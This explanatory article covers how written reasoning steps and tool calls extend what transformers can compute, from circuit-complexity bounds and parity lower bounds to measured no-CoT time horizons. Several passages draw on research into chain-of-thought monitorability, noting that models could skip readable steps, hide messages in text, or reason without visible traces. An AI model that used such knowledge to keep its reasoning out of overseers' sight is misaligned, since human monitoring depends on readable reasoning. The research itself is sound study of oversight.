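# The limits that written reasoning and tool calls place on language models

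## How does writing out steps change what a language model computes?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which do a limited amount of step-by-step work for each piece. When a calculation needs more than that, the model normally has to write intermediate results and use them to continue, so the writing is part of the computation. On a problem with many steps, such as a proof or a repair to a program, a transformer usually writes intermediate results before it answers, and it may also write commands that make other software do part of the work.

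Some limits on what a language model can compute, with or without written steps, follow from its architecture, and researchers have proofs about them. Changing the wording of a problem, its layout or the required form of the answer can also affect the result. How much it does depends on the particular model, the prompt and the software around it, and some of the performance losses that researchers measured a few years ago have since shrunk.

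### What happens in one forward pass

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) formally describes how these layers work.

Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every position. The score q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. In models that generate text, a mask excludes every position after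 i, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

After the last layer, the vector at the last position gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and sampling picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model appends the new token to its input and runs again.

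A transformer can process all positions within a layer at the same time. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, this made transformers practical to train at great size, because the training text already exists and developers can process all of it at once across many processors. The advantage largely disappears in ordinary use, because the model still writes one token after another.

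### Where information can travel

A vector in one layer depends only on vectors in the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones, so information moves up the layers and forward along the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that information can take at most as many steps as there are layers, and that a longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper.

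*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) examined Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 94 layers. If a useful result first appears in layer 60, layers 61 to 94 can use it, at that position and at every later one. Layers 1 to 60 cannot, because a layer's output goes only to higher layers within the network. But if the model writes the result as a token, that token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and all 94 layers can work on it. With 100 written tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from 94 layers to about 9,400.

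*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, as a transformer's working memory. Complexity theorists have proved that, with enough written steps, transformers can solve problems that they probably can't solve in any single pass. But each token records only one choice from the vocabulary, and the rest of the information in the model's final vector does not reach the first layer on the next pass.

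### 47 × 36 at once and in steps

Suppose a model must reply to "47 × 36" with the product alone. The school method goes from right to left because each place after the units depends on the carry from the place before it. The units give 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 4. The tens give 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45, or 49 with the carry, so the next digit is 9 and the carry is again 4. The hundreds give 4 × 3 = 12, or 16 with the carry, so the answer is 1692.

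A model normally writes the number from left to right. It has to write the 6 in the hundreds place before the 9 and the 2, but the 6 depends on the carries from both of those places, so the network must work out the carries internally. In the tests of *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), most two-digit products were not single tokens, so even a direct answer may take a few forward passes. The only new information in the later passes is the answer's leading digits, which help little with the rest.

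A transformer can learn to multiply without writing out the steps. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a two-layer transformer that multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, reading and writing the digits in reverse order. Its first layer computed products of single digits and stored them at various positions in the text. The second layer then collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. The researchers first trained this model with written partial products, then gradually removed them. The same architecture stayed below 1% accuracy when trained on questions and answers alone, and a 12-layer version did no better. So a model that fails to answer directly may have enough layers but not have learned the method in training.

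With written steps, the calculation looks like this:

| The model writes | Later passes can read, from the first layer up | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 6 = 282 | 282 | 47 × 30, then the sum |
| 47 × 30 = 1410 | 282 and 1410 | one addition |
| 282 + 1410 = 1692 | 1692 | copying the answer |

While the model works out 1410, it does not need to keep 282 in its internal vectors, because 282 is already in the text. Once both partial products are written, the model no longer needs the original factors and can use every layer for the addition.

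There is direct evidence that models use the numbers they write. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model to multiply with written working, then altered single numbers in that working. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 during 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of the correct product, 59451. They also found that a model trained on working with only numbers and symbols did about as well as one whose working included connecting words. But the model did not use every written number. When it multiplied by 1, it tended to copy the other factor regardless of the altered carry.

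A model must still compute each written step within the forward passes that produce it. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that handled single-digit products and sums of two numbers almost perfectly but got 0% of multi-digit multiplications right. The prescribed format required it to add as many as nine terms in one step, without a running total. A written mistake also becomes input for later steps. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B calculated both partial products of 62 × 79 correctly, as 558 and 4340. It then wrote their sum as 4858 instead of 4898 and gave 4858 as its final answer.

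Strong models no longer need to write out steps for a product as small as 47 × 36. As of July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues reported that most models solved more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without any written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 98.5% of four-digit ones, though that figure may be slightly high because the researchers discarded replies in which a model reasoned anyway. The models still could not do five-digit multiplications.

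### Why a model writes its steps

A model may write out its work because its architecture allows no other way to do the computation, because it was prompted or trained to write steps, or because the surrounding software requires a certain kind of text. The transcript often looks the same in all three cases, but the consequences differ.

The architecture of a standard transformer forces it to write out steps during a long serial computation, where each step needs the result of the one before. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts bounds on how long a computation can get before it must appear as readable text. Some experimental designs feed internal vectors back into the network and can reason at length without words.

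It is harder to tell whether a given practical task requires written steps. An experiment by He and colleagues had open reasoning models write a chain of thought for competition math problems from MATH-500 and AIME, then erased it before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, so these models clearly relied on what they had written. The result does not prove that every transformer would need written steps, because nobody knows the best score a model could reach on those problems without them.

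Prompts and training lead models to write out steps even where the architecture does not require them. When asked for 47 × 36, a model may write partial products because its training favoured doing so, even though it could have given 1692 immediately. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity and warn that it is less dependable than necessity. For instance, a length penalty during training could make a model skip steps that it used to write.

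An interface can also restrict the form of a model's output. A program may accept only an answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields, or a model may be able to act only through a tool call, text in a fixed form that makes outside software run. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. If the model sends 47 × 36 to a calculator, the harness puts 1692 into the text, and the next forward pass processes it like any other text. The model only has to write the request correctly, because the tool does the arithmetic. If a form has one field for the answer and no room before it, the model has to answer without writing out steps first.

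The steps a model needs to write out, as opposed to those it only tends to write out, change from one generation to the next. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, without written steps, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that its successor had the same chance on tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour.

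### From scratchpads to reasoning models

The idea of having a transformer write out intermediate steps goes back at least to *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). Models at the time struggled with long addition, which the researchers attributed partly to having to produce the answer in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. They trained models to write the steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. After training on sums of up to eight digits, larger models with a scratchpad solved some sums with nine or ten digits, while models without one solved none.

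In tests by Nye and colleagues, which are now dated, a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) evaluated 20.1% of simple polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without. The scratchpad did not always help. With a small training set of real Python programs, the scratchpad model predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, while the model that answered directly predicted 10%. Nye and colleagues also saw a possible benefit in limiting each step to a definite token, which could keep small internal errors from building up.

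In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out steps without extra training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution first gives the 6 new balls, then adds 5 + 6 to get 11. With this method, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 18% to 57%. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved.

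Wei and colleagues ran two control experiments. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning steps. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. In both, accuracy was about the same as with no steps, so for those models both the content of the steps and their place before the answer mattered.

Researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could trigger the same behaviour without worked examples (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023). *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a scratchpad, a workspace whose entries later steps reuse, from a chain of thought, a sequence of values that isn't managed in this way. The distinction is about how the text is organised, but in a transformer both techniques depend on output being fed back as input.

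Agent loops also bring information from the outside world into the text a model works from. ReAct, a method from 2022, alternated written thoughts with actions such as searches, and added the results to the text. In current agents, the harness repeats this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done, without a person steering each turn.

From 2024 on, developers also trained models to write out steps. OpenAI's o1 and, in 2025, DeepSeek's R1 were early reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for one. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, mostly with a reward for the final result. According to Korbak and colleagues, the chain of thought then changes only indirectly, depending on how much it helps to earn that reward. Such a reward does not require the steps to stay readable, but Korbak and colleagues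 think the steps have stayed readable because models pick up the habit of writing in natural language from human text earlier in training.

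## Which problems require written steps, and how many?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation that needs more and more dependent steps as the input grows will eventually not fit in one forward pass. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry they need as inputs get longer. Researchers have used it to work out which problems don't fit in a forward pass and how many written steps those problems need.

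### Circuits, TC0, L and P

The theory compares a forward pass with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take in bits and output one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can compute at the same time, so depth measures the longest serial computation in the circuit.

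Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with constant depth and polynomial size, meaning that the size grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which allows a shallow circuit to count. Without majority gates, the same definition gives a smaller class, AC0.

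L and P describe what ordinary step-by-step programs can solve. L contains the problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of n. For an input of a million symbols, that is a small multiple of 20 bits, enough for a few counters but not for a copy of the input. P contains those that a program can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Every problem in TC0 is also in L, and every problem in L is also in P. Theorists generally believe that P is much larger than TC0, but Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether they are equal as an open question in August 2026.

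### Why one forward pass stays within TC0

The proof builds a small circuit for each part of the transformer and joins the circuits. Within a layer, each position multiplies and adds short numbers, which a circuit of constant depth can do. Attention also averages up to n values, which requires majority gates. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth, and a model with 94 layers becomes 94 such circuits in a row. The total depth does not grow with the length of the text.

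This argument depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. Theorists usually allow a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to record a position in the text or to spread attention evenly over all of it. With a constant number of bits, a weight of 1/n becomes too small to represent as the text grows. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with this limit fall within AC0. Unlimited precision would make a transformer more powerful, but researchers widely regard it as unrealistic.

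Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list three problems that a transformer probably can't solve for inputs of every length if it answers without written steps. The first is simulating an arbitrary finite automaton, a device that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The second is deciding whether a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way links, has a path from one given point to another. The third is solving a system of linear equations. Each result depends on the unproven assumption that TC0 differs from some larger class. For automata, that class is NC1, which lies between TC0 and L and allows circuit depth to grow with log n.

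### What longer traces add

Merrill and Sabharwal then let the transformer write t(n) tokens before it answers, where t(n) can grow with the input. They compared it with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time. If CoT(t(n)) stands for everything a transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens, their main result is:

- TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))
- CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)
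- CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors

A transformer that writes t(n) tokens can do whatever a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer within the stated memory or the stated time. The time limit follows because the model runs n + t(n) forward passes, and each one compares the current position with at most n + t(n) others. The memory limit is low because the machine only has to store the written tokens between passes. It can work through each pass in logarithmic memory and reuse that memory for the next.

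| Written steps | What they are enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | part of TC0 | TC0 |
| About log n | no known problem that needs them | L |
| About n | every finite automaton, and any linear-time Turing machine | roughly quadratic time, with memory proportional to n |
| Polynomial in n | every problem in P | P |

A logarithmic trace is only about 20 tokens long for an input of a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem for which it would help, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give a tighter limit that places transformers with such traces still within TC0. A linear trace helps much more because it lets the model carry a state from one token to the next across the entire input.

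Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P when the length of their written trace is polynomial in the length of the input. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class, but the result has little practical meaning for large inputs. If a problem took n³ steps, an input of 1,000 tokens would require a billion written steps.

### How written tokens replace a tape

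A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell and a fixed set of internal states. At each step it reads the symbol under the head. The symbol and the current state together determine the next state, the symbol to write and whether the head moves left or right.

A transformer cannot go back and alter a token, so it can't keep an up-to-date copy of the tape. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each written token records a change instead: the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. To produce the next token, the transformer does the following in its layers:

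1. It adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was over the same cell.
3. It retrieves the symbol written at that step, which is what the cell now contains.

Suppose the head starts at cell 1. The first token records "write A, move right" and the second records "write B, move left". The moves cancel out, so the head is back at cell 1. The last symbol written there was A, so the machine now reads A. A feed-forward network applies the machine's rule for A and the current state, and the next token records the result.

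Attention computes averages, not sums, so after i tokens the model has the head's position h only as h/i, and the denominator differs from token to token. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this problem with layer normalisation, which transformers already use to rescale their vectors. They build a vector from h/i and 1/i and scale it to length one, which cancels the i. Two such vectors then match if and only if the head positions are equal, so an attention head can find the right earlier token.

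The construction assumes an idealised transformer in which attention divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score, no token attends to itself, and the normalisation is slightly more general than usual. The upper limits in the table hold without the last two assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a more recent proof that ordinary softmax transformers can also simulate any Turing machine if their traces can be as long as necessary.

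### Parity, one bit at a time

Merrill and Sabharwal showed how many steps are enough. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved how many are necessary for several problems. They used a simplified model called unique hard attention, in which each attention head takes its value from the single highest-scoring position rather than from a weighted sum, as in softmax attention.

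Their simplest problem is parity: does a string of bits contain an odd or an even number of 1s? For the string 101101, a model can write the parity after each bit, with 1 for odd and 0 for even:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last entry is 0, so the number of 1s is even. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so a single forward pass can compute it easily. But the trace is as long as the input. Amiri and colleagues proved that, with hard attention, any trace that solves parity must have a length at least proportional to the input length n.

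Like parity, the AND function, which outputs 1 only if all the bits are 1, can depend on every bit of the input. Yet a transformer can compute AND with no written steps. One attention head gives the highest score to any 0 in the input, so it reads a 1 only if there are no 0s. Each head reads only one position, but the whole input helps determine which one. A proof for parity has to rule out shortcuts of this kind.

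### Why a short trace cannot compute parity

The proof assumes that a sublinear trace works and derives a contradiction. A sublinear trace, such as one of length √n, becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the input as n grows. The proof fixes some input bits, lets the others vary, and tracks what the transformer can still detect.

In the first stage, Amiri and colleagues fix a modest share of the input bits so that every internal vector at the input positions depends on at most c of the remaining free bits, where c depends on the number of layers and heads but not on n. This is possible because if a few well-placed bits guarantee some position a high score, a hard-attention head will ignore most of the rest. They remove one layer at a time and show that a random choice of bits to fix has some chance of working, so a suitable choice must exist. They adapt this argument from a classic technique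 for proving that constant-depth circuits without majority gates cannot compute parity.

The second stage fixes the written tokens one at a time. When it reaches a token, all earlier tokens are already the same for every input that remains possible. For each attention head, it finds the position that could reach the highest score on any of those inputs. If that position holds a written token, its vector is already fixed and no bits need to be set. If it holds an input bit, its vector depends on at most c free bits, and setting them to the values that produce the highest score makes the head attend to that position. Once this is done for every head in every layer, the new token no longer depends on any free bit. Each written token therefore requires setting at most c × (heads per layer) × (layers) input bits, which is again a constant.

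Suppose, for illustration, that the input has a million bits, the first stage leaves 900,000 free, and each written token fixes 200 more. A trace of 1,000 tokens then fixes 200,000 bits. Fixing those bits determines the whole trace, including the answer, while 700,000 input bits can still vary. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must be wrong for some of these inputs. For the answer to be right on every input, the trace has to be long enough to fix nearly all the free bits, so its length must grow in proportion to n.

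AND escapes the argument because setting one bit to 0 settles its answer, however many bits remain free.

The same reasoning divides all finite automata into two groups. If an automaton's problem is in AC0, a hard-attention transformer can solve it without writing anything. Otherwise, the transformer's written trace must be at least proportional to the input length, so no automaton needs a trace of intermediate length, such as √n.

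### Multiplication, medians and paths

Amiri and colleagues applied their method to three other problems. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Problem | Minimum trace length | A trace that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | the n running parities |
| Product of two n-bit numbers | n, even for its middle bit alone | n log n tokens for the whole product |
| Median of n numbers | n | the lower half of the numbers, in order |
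| Path in a graph with E links and V points | E log V | a search outward from the starting point |

School multiplication takes about n² steps because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. The n log n trace uses a method based on the Fourier transform, which is faster for large numbers. That trace may not be the shortest possible, because the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a way to multiply integers in fewer than n log n steps. If a Turing machine can run this method in that many steps, a transformer can run it in a correspondingly short trace.

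The path problem contains parity as a special case. A bit string can be turned into a graph with two points for each stage, one labeled "even so far" and one labeled "odd so far". A 0 links each point to the point with the same label at the next stage, and a 1 links it to the point with the other label. A path from the first "even" point to the last one exists exactly when the number of 1s is even. So a transformer that could solve the path problem with a very short trace could also compute parity with a very short trace.

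None of these minimums is much larger than the input length, and Amiri and colleagues explain why it would be hard to prove a larger one. A written trace can imitate a Turing machine step by step, so a proof that some problem needs a quadratic trace would also show that a Turing machine needs more than linear time to solve it. Theorists have found such results extremely difficult to prove, even for problems they believe are much harder than these.

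### How many steps a trained model can skip

A minimum proportional to n still lets a model reduce the number of written steps by a constant factor. It could write every second running parity, or every tenth, without contradicting the theorem. Amiri and colleagues tested how many steps can be skipped by training ordinary softmax transformers on parity, with strings of 1 to 500 bits. They gave some models the complete trace and others only every k-th step. The models succeeded across the range of lengths up to about k = 3.

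At k = 3, the trace for 101101 contains only the parities after the third and sixth bits. To write the second parity, the model has to combine the first with three new bits in one pass. The small models in the experiment could do this reliably, but not much more. For the median, even k = 2 led to some failures. These limits depend on the model and its training, so a larger network might be able to skip more steps.

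The other problems followed a similar pattern. Two-layer transformers trained to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits did not generalise without written steps, but the n log n trace worked at every length. When tested on 12-digit numbers without a trace, they made most of their errors in the middle digits of the product. On random graphs of 5 to 35 points, models without a trace did no better than chance except on very small graphs, while those with a full search trace were always right. For parity and multiplication, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini wrote traces that grew at least in proportion to the input.

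This is compatible with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 multiplies most four-digit numbers without writing anything. A bound on growth does not rule out solving a problem of one fixed size, and more layers or better training can raise the size at which a model starts to need written steps.

### How far the proofs reach

Amiri and colleagues proved worst-case results. If a transformer's trace is too short for inputs of a given length, the transformer must fail on at least one input of that length, but it may still be right on most others. They leave the average case open.

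The theorem also gives no usable number for a real prompt. In the proof, each layer replaces c with c × (2^c × k × H + 1) for binary input, where H is the number of heads and k is a whole number that depends on how many bits must stay free. Even with two heads and k = 1, c goes from 1 to 5 after one layer, to 325 after two and to more than 10^100 after three. The argument therefore applies only to inputs far longer than any actual text. It proves that the trace must keep growing with the input, but the trained models are better evidence of how soon this matters.

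A more basic limitation is the assumption of hard attention. Amiri and colleagues defend it partly by citing studies that found trained language models rely heavily on heads that focus on a few positions. But softmax attention, unlike hard attention, can average all the bits of a string and so find what fraction of them are 1s. Similarly, parity is in TC0 because a shallow circuit with majority gates can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that computes parity without written steps. The linear minimum therefore doesn't apply to every kind of transformer, and Amiri and colleagues ask, as an open problem, whether some other model could solve their tasks with a sublinear trace that it can also learn in practice.

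The limits based on TC0 do cover softmax attention, but they assume that TC0 does not equal NC1, which is unproved. If the two classes were equal, the argument that transformers need written steps to simulate automata would fail. Hardly anyone expects them to be equal, and the question may be settled soon. OpenAI and Anthropic proved in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP itself now seemed near. That proof would not separate TC0 from NC1, which are much smaller classes.

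Some results avoid both hard attention and unproved assumptions. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu about chains of table lookups, in which the entry found in one table gives the place to look in the next. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer of constant depth can follow such a chain in one pass only if its width (the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the bits per number) grows as some power of the input length. A wide enough network might still manage the task, but the theorem shows that serial work can require a large width when a transformer writes no intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues note that Chen, Peng and Wu also proved that chain of thought helps with this kind of task.

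### Expressible and learnable

A problem is expressible for a transformer if some setting of its parameters solves it. It is learnable if training finds such a setting from a reasonable amount of data. A proof that no setting works also rules out learning, but a proof that one exists does not show that training will find it. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their own constructions show only that a transformer could use its written steps to simulate a Turing machine, not that it would learn to.

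Parity is the standard example of a function that softmax transformers can express without written steps but consistently fail to learn on long strings in experiments. Amiri and colleagues explain this failure with a quantity called sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes f(x). The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs of a given length.

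Flipping any bit of a six-bit string changes its parity, so the average sensitivity of parity is 6. The average for the AND of six bits is 12/64, or about 0.19, because the string 111111 has sensitivity 6, the six strings with a single 0 have sensitivity 1, and the other 57 strings have sensitivity 0. As strings get longer, the average grows for parity and shrinks towards zero for AND.

According to Amiri and colleagues, Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that transformers have difficulty learning highly sensitive functions. Training aims to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. If a function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input's length, the parameter settings that give a low loss are very sharp minima, where a tiny change in the parameters greatly increases the loss. Gradient descent, the usual training method, rarely reaches such minima.

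The averaging method for parity suggests why. In a string of 1,000 bits, 500 ones give an average of 0.500 and 501 ones give 0.501. The network must answer "even" to the first and "odd" to the second, then switch back at 0.502. A slight error in its weights is enough to make it confuse neighbouring values. If the model writes out the running parities, each new token depends on only two bits, the last written parity and the next input bit. The sensitivity of each step is then 2, however long the string is.

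Sensitivity also explains a difference between addition and multiplication. Both are in TC0, so a transformer could in principle do either in one pass. But the digits of a sum have low average sensitivity, while the middle digits of a product, which the trained models got wrong, have high sensitivity. Bai and colleagues' model for four-digit multiplication, which needed written steps during training but not afterwards, is consistent with this explanation.

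Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, tried to turn this explanation into a formal guarantee about learning. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each over some subset of the bits. They call the size of the largest subset the degree D and the number of terms the sparsity ω. They built a small transformer for such functions and showed that its sharpness grows at most in proportion to ωD³. From this they derived an upper bound on a trained model's error on new inputs. For the parity of n bits, the bound grows linearly with n if the model writes its steps and exponentially if it doesn't.

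The true error could be much lower than an upper bound that grows exponentially, so the bound does not prove that learning must fail. The result also assumes that training finds a solution no sharper, and with no larger parameters, than the one constructed for the proof. In the experiments, the trained models were less sharp and had smaller parameters, both by a factor of about 100, which makes the assumption plausible. However, the purely mathematical version of the bound is very loose. For functions of 20 bits with D = 2 and ω = 10, it only becomes informative at about two billion training examples, although there are only slightly more than a million different inputs. A version that replaces one term with a measured value becomes informative at 8,192 examples.

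Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, studied how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. They analysed an algorithm that learns each step of a worked example separately and then chains the steps together. They proved that a transformer can carry out this algorithm, and that the whole task is then only as hard to learn as its hardest step. The algorithm can learn sparse parity, the parity of a small unknown subset of the bits, if the examples include suitable intermediate steps, but no number of examples is enough without them.

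The impossibility result covers only that one algorithm, so a transformer that learns another way might still succeed. Sparse parity also differs from the parity of a whole string, because part of the difficulty is finding which bits count. Still, tests on existing language models agreed with the theory. The models' accuracy rose as Yang and colleagues made the hardest step easier, regardless of the task's overall complexity. On two difficult Boolean functions, well-chosen steps sometimes raised accuracy from near chance to nearly perfect.

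## How much can a model work out without writing anything down?

The proofs about written steps describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and don't show how hard a question a current model can answer straight away. Researchers measure this with no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) tests, in which they forbid models to write any intermediate steps and see which questions they still get right.

### The no-CoT time horizon

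A 2026 study by Francis Rhys Ward, Dewi Gould and colleagues, published by Redwood Research, estimated that GPT-5.5 can do at most about three minutes' worth of human work without writing anything down. It is the broadest such study, covering 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text.

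The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each benchmark and restricted the output format to prevent written reasoning. This is harder to enforce in programming and tool-use tasks, because a model can reason in code comments. The prompts for those tasks allowed only tool calls, and some also banned comments. The main results rely mostly on questions with short answers, which leave little room to hide reasoning.

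The researchers measured each question's difficulty in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. The second, called the reasoning-token anchor, was the number of tokens in the shortest successful attempt out of eight by o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, though the other models rarely solved those without written steps anyway.

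For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of solving a question that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply the chance falls. At t = h the chance is 50%, and h is the time horizon. If h is 3 minutes and b is 1, for example, the model solves 80% of questions that take a person 45 seconds and 20% of those that take 12 minutes.

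GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens when measured by the reasoning-token anchor. Across all the models, the time horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691), and the token horizon doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). The intervals come from repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a different random sample of benchmarks, questions and model runs.

Horizons with written reasoning have grown faster. Kwa and colleagues at the evaluator METR found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks, and a later version with new tasks gives 131 days for models since 2023. At the 182-day rate, the horizon with written reasoning grows about fourfold while the no-CoT horizon doubles. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. But the two horizons rose together until GPT-4 and then diverged, and Redwood Research attributes most of the later gains to written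 reasoning.

The no-CoT horizon may also have started to grow faster. Redwood Research extrapolated its trend to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, but the low end of the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is already 8 minutes. Part of the growth seems to come from better base models, which are models trained only to predict text, before any further training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that the better a base model predicts text, the more the finished model can do without written steps.

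### How far to trust the three minutes

Many of the human times are estimates. The researchers had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest, with human examples in its prompt. When they used only questions with measured times, the doubling time changed little, to 349 days, but the interval widened to 166–1,883 days. Only one of the benchmarks behind the main trend takes people more than half an hour, so the data provide little evidence about horizons of that length.

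A correct answer may also come from memory. The benchmarks include some factual questions, and a model may have seen a published mathematics problem and its solution. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90% of problems from several well-known competition sets without written steps. It did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which is a strong sign of memorisation. For his own tests, he collected 907 mostly easy problems from less exposed sources, chiefly American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. Opus 4.5 scored 45% on these, and its accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

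The tests may also understate what reasoning models can do, because these models are not used to answering at once. Redwood Research therefore regards its figures as a lower bound. The study's doubling time of roughly a year is consistent across subject areas, ranging from 246 to 387 days, but the exact horizon of any one model is much less certain.

### More room, but no more depth

Some no-CoT tests add filler tokens before the model answers, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. These tokens are the same for every question, so they carry no information about the answer. But the network computes vectors at their positions in every layer, and attention can move information from the question to those positions and from them to the answer. Each filler token therefore gives the model one more position for parallel computation.

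Filler tokens, such as repeated dots, do not lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps a transformer can perform. When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result returns as input to the first layer, but a dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back. In circuit terms, filler makes the circuit larger but not deeper, and a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens stays within TC0.

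Parallel work can still help with a problem that looks serial. When adding two numbers, for instance, a network could work out the next digit for both possible carries at the same time, then pick the right digit once it knows the carry.

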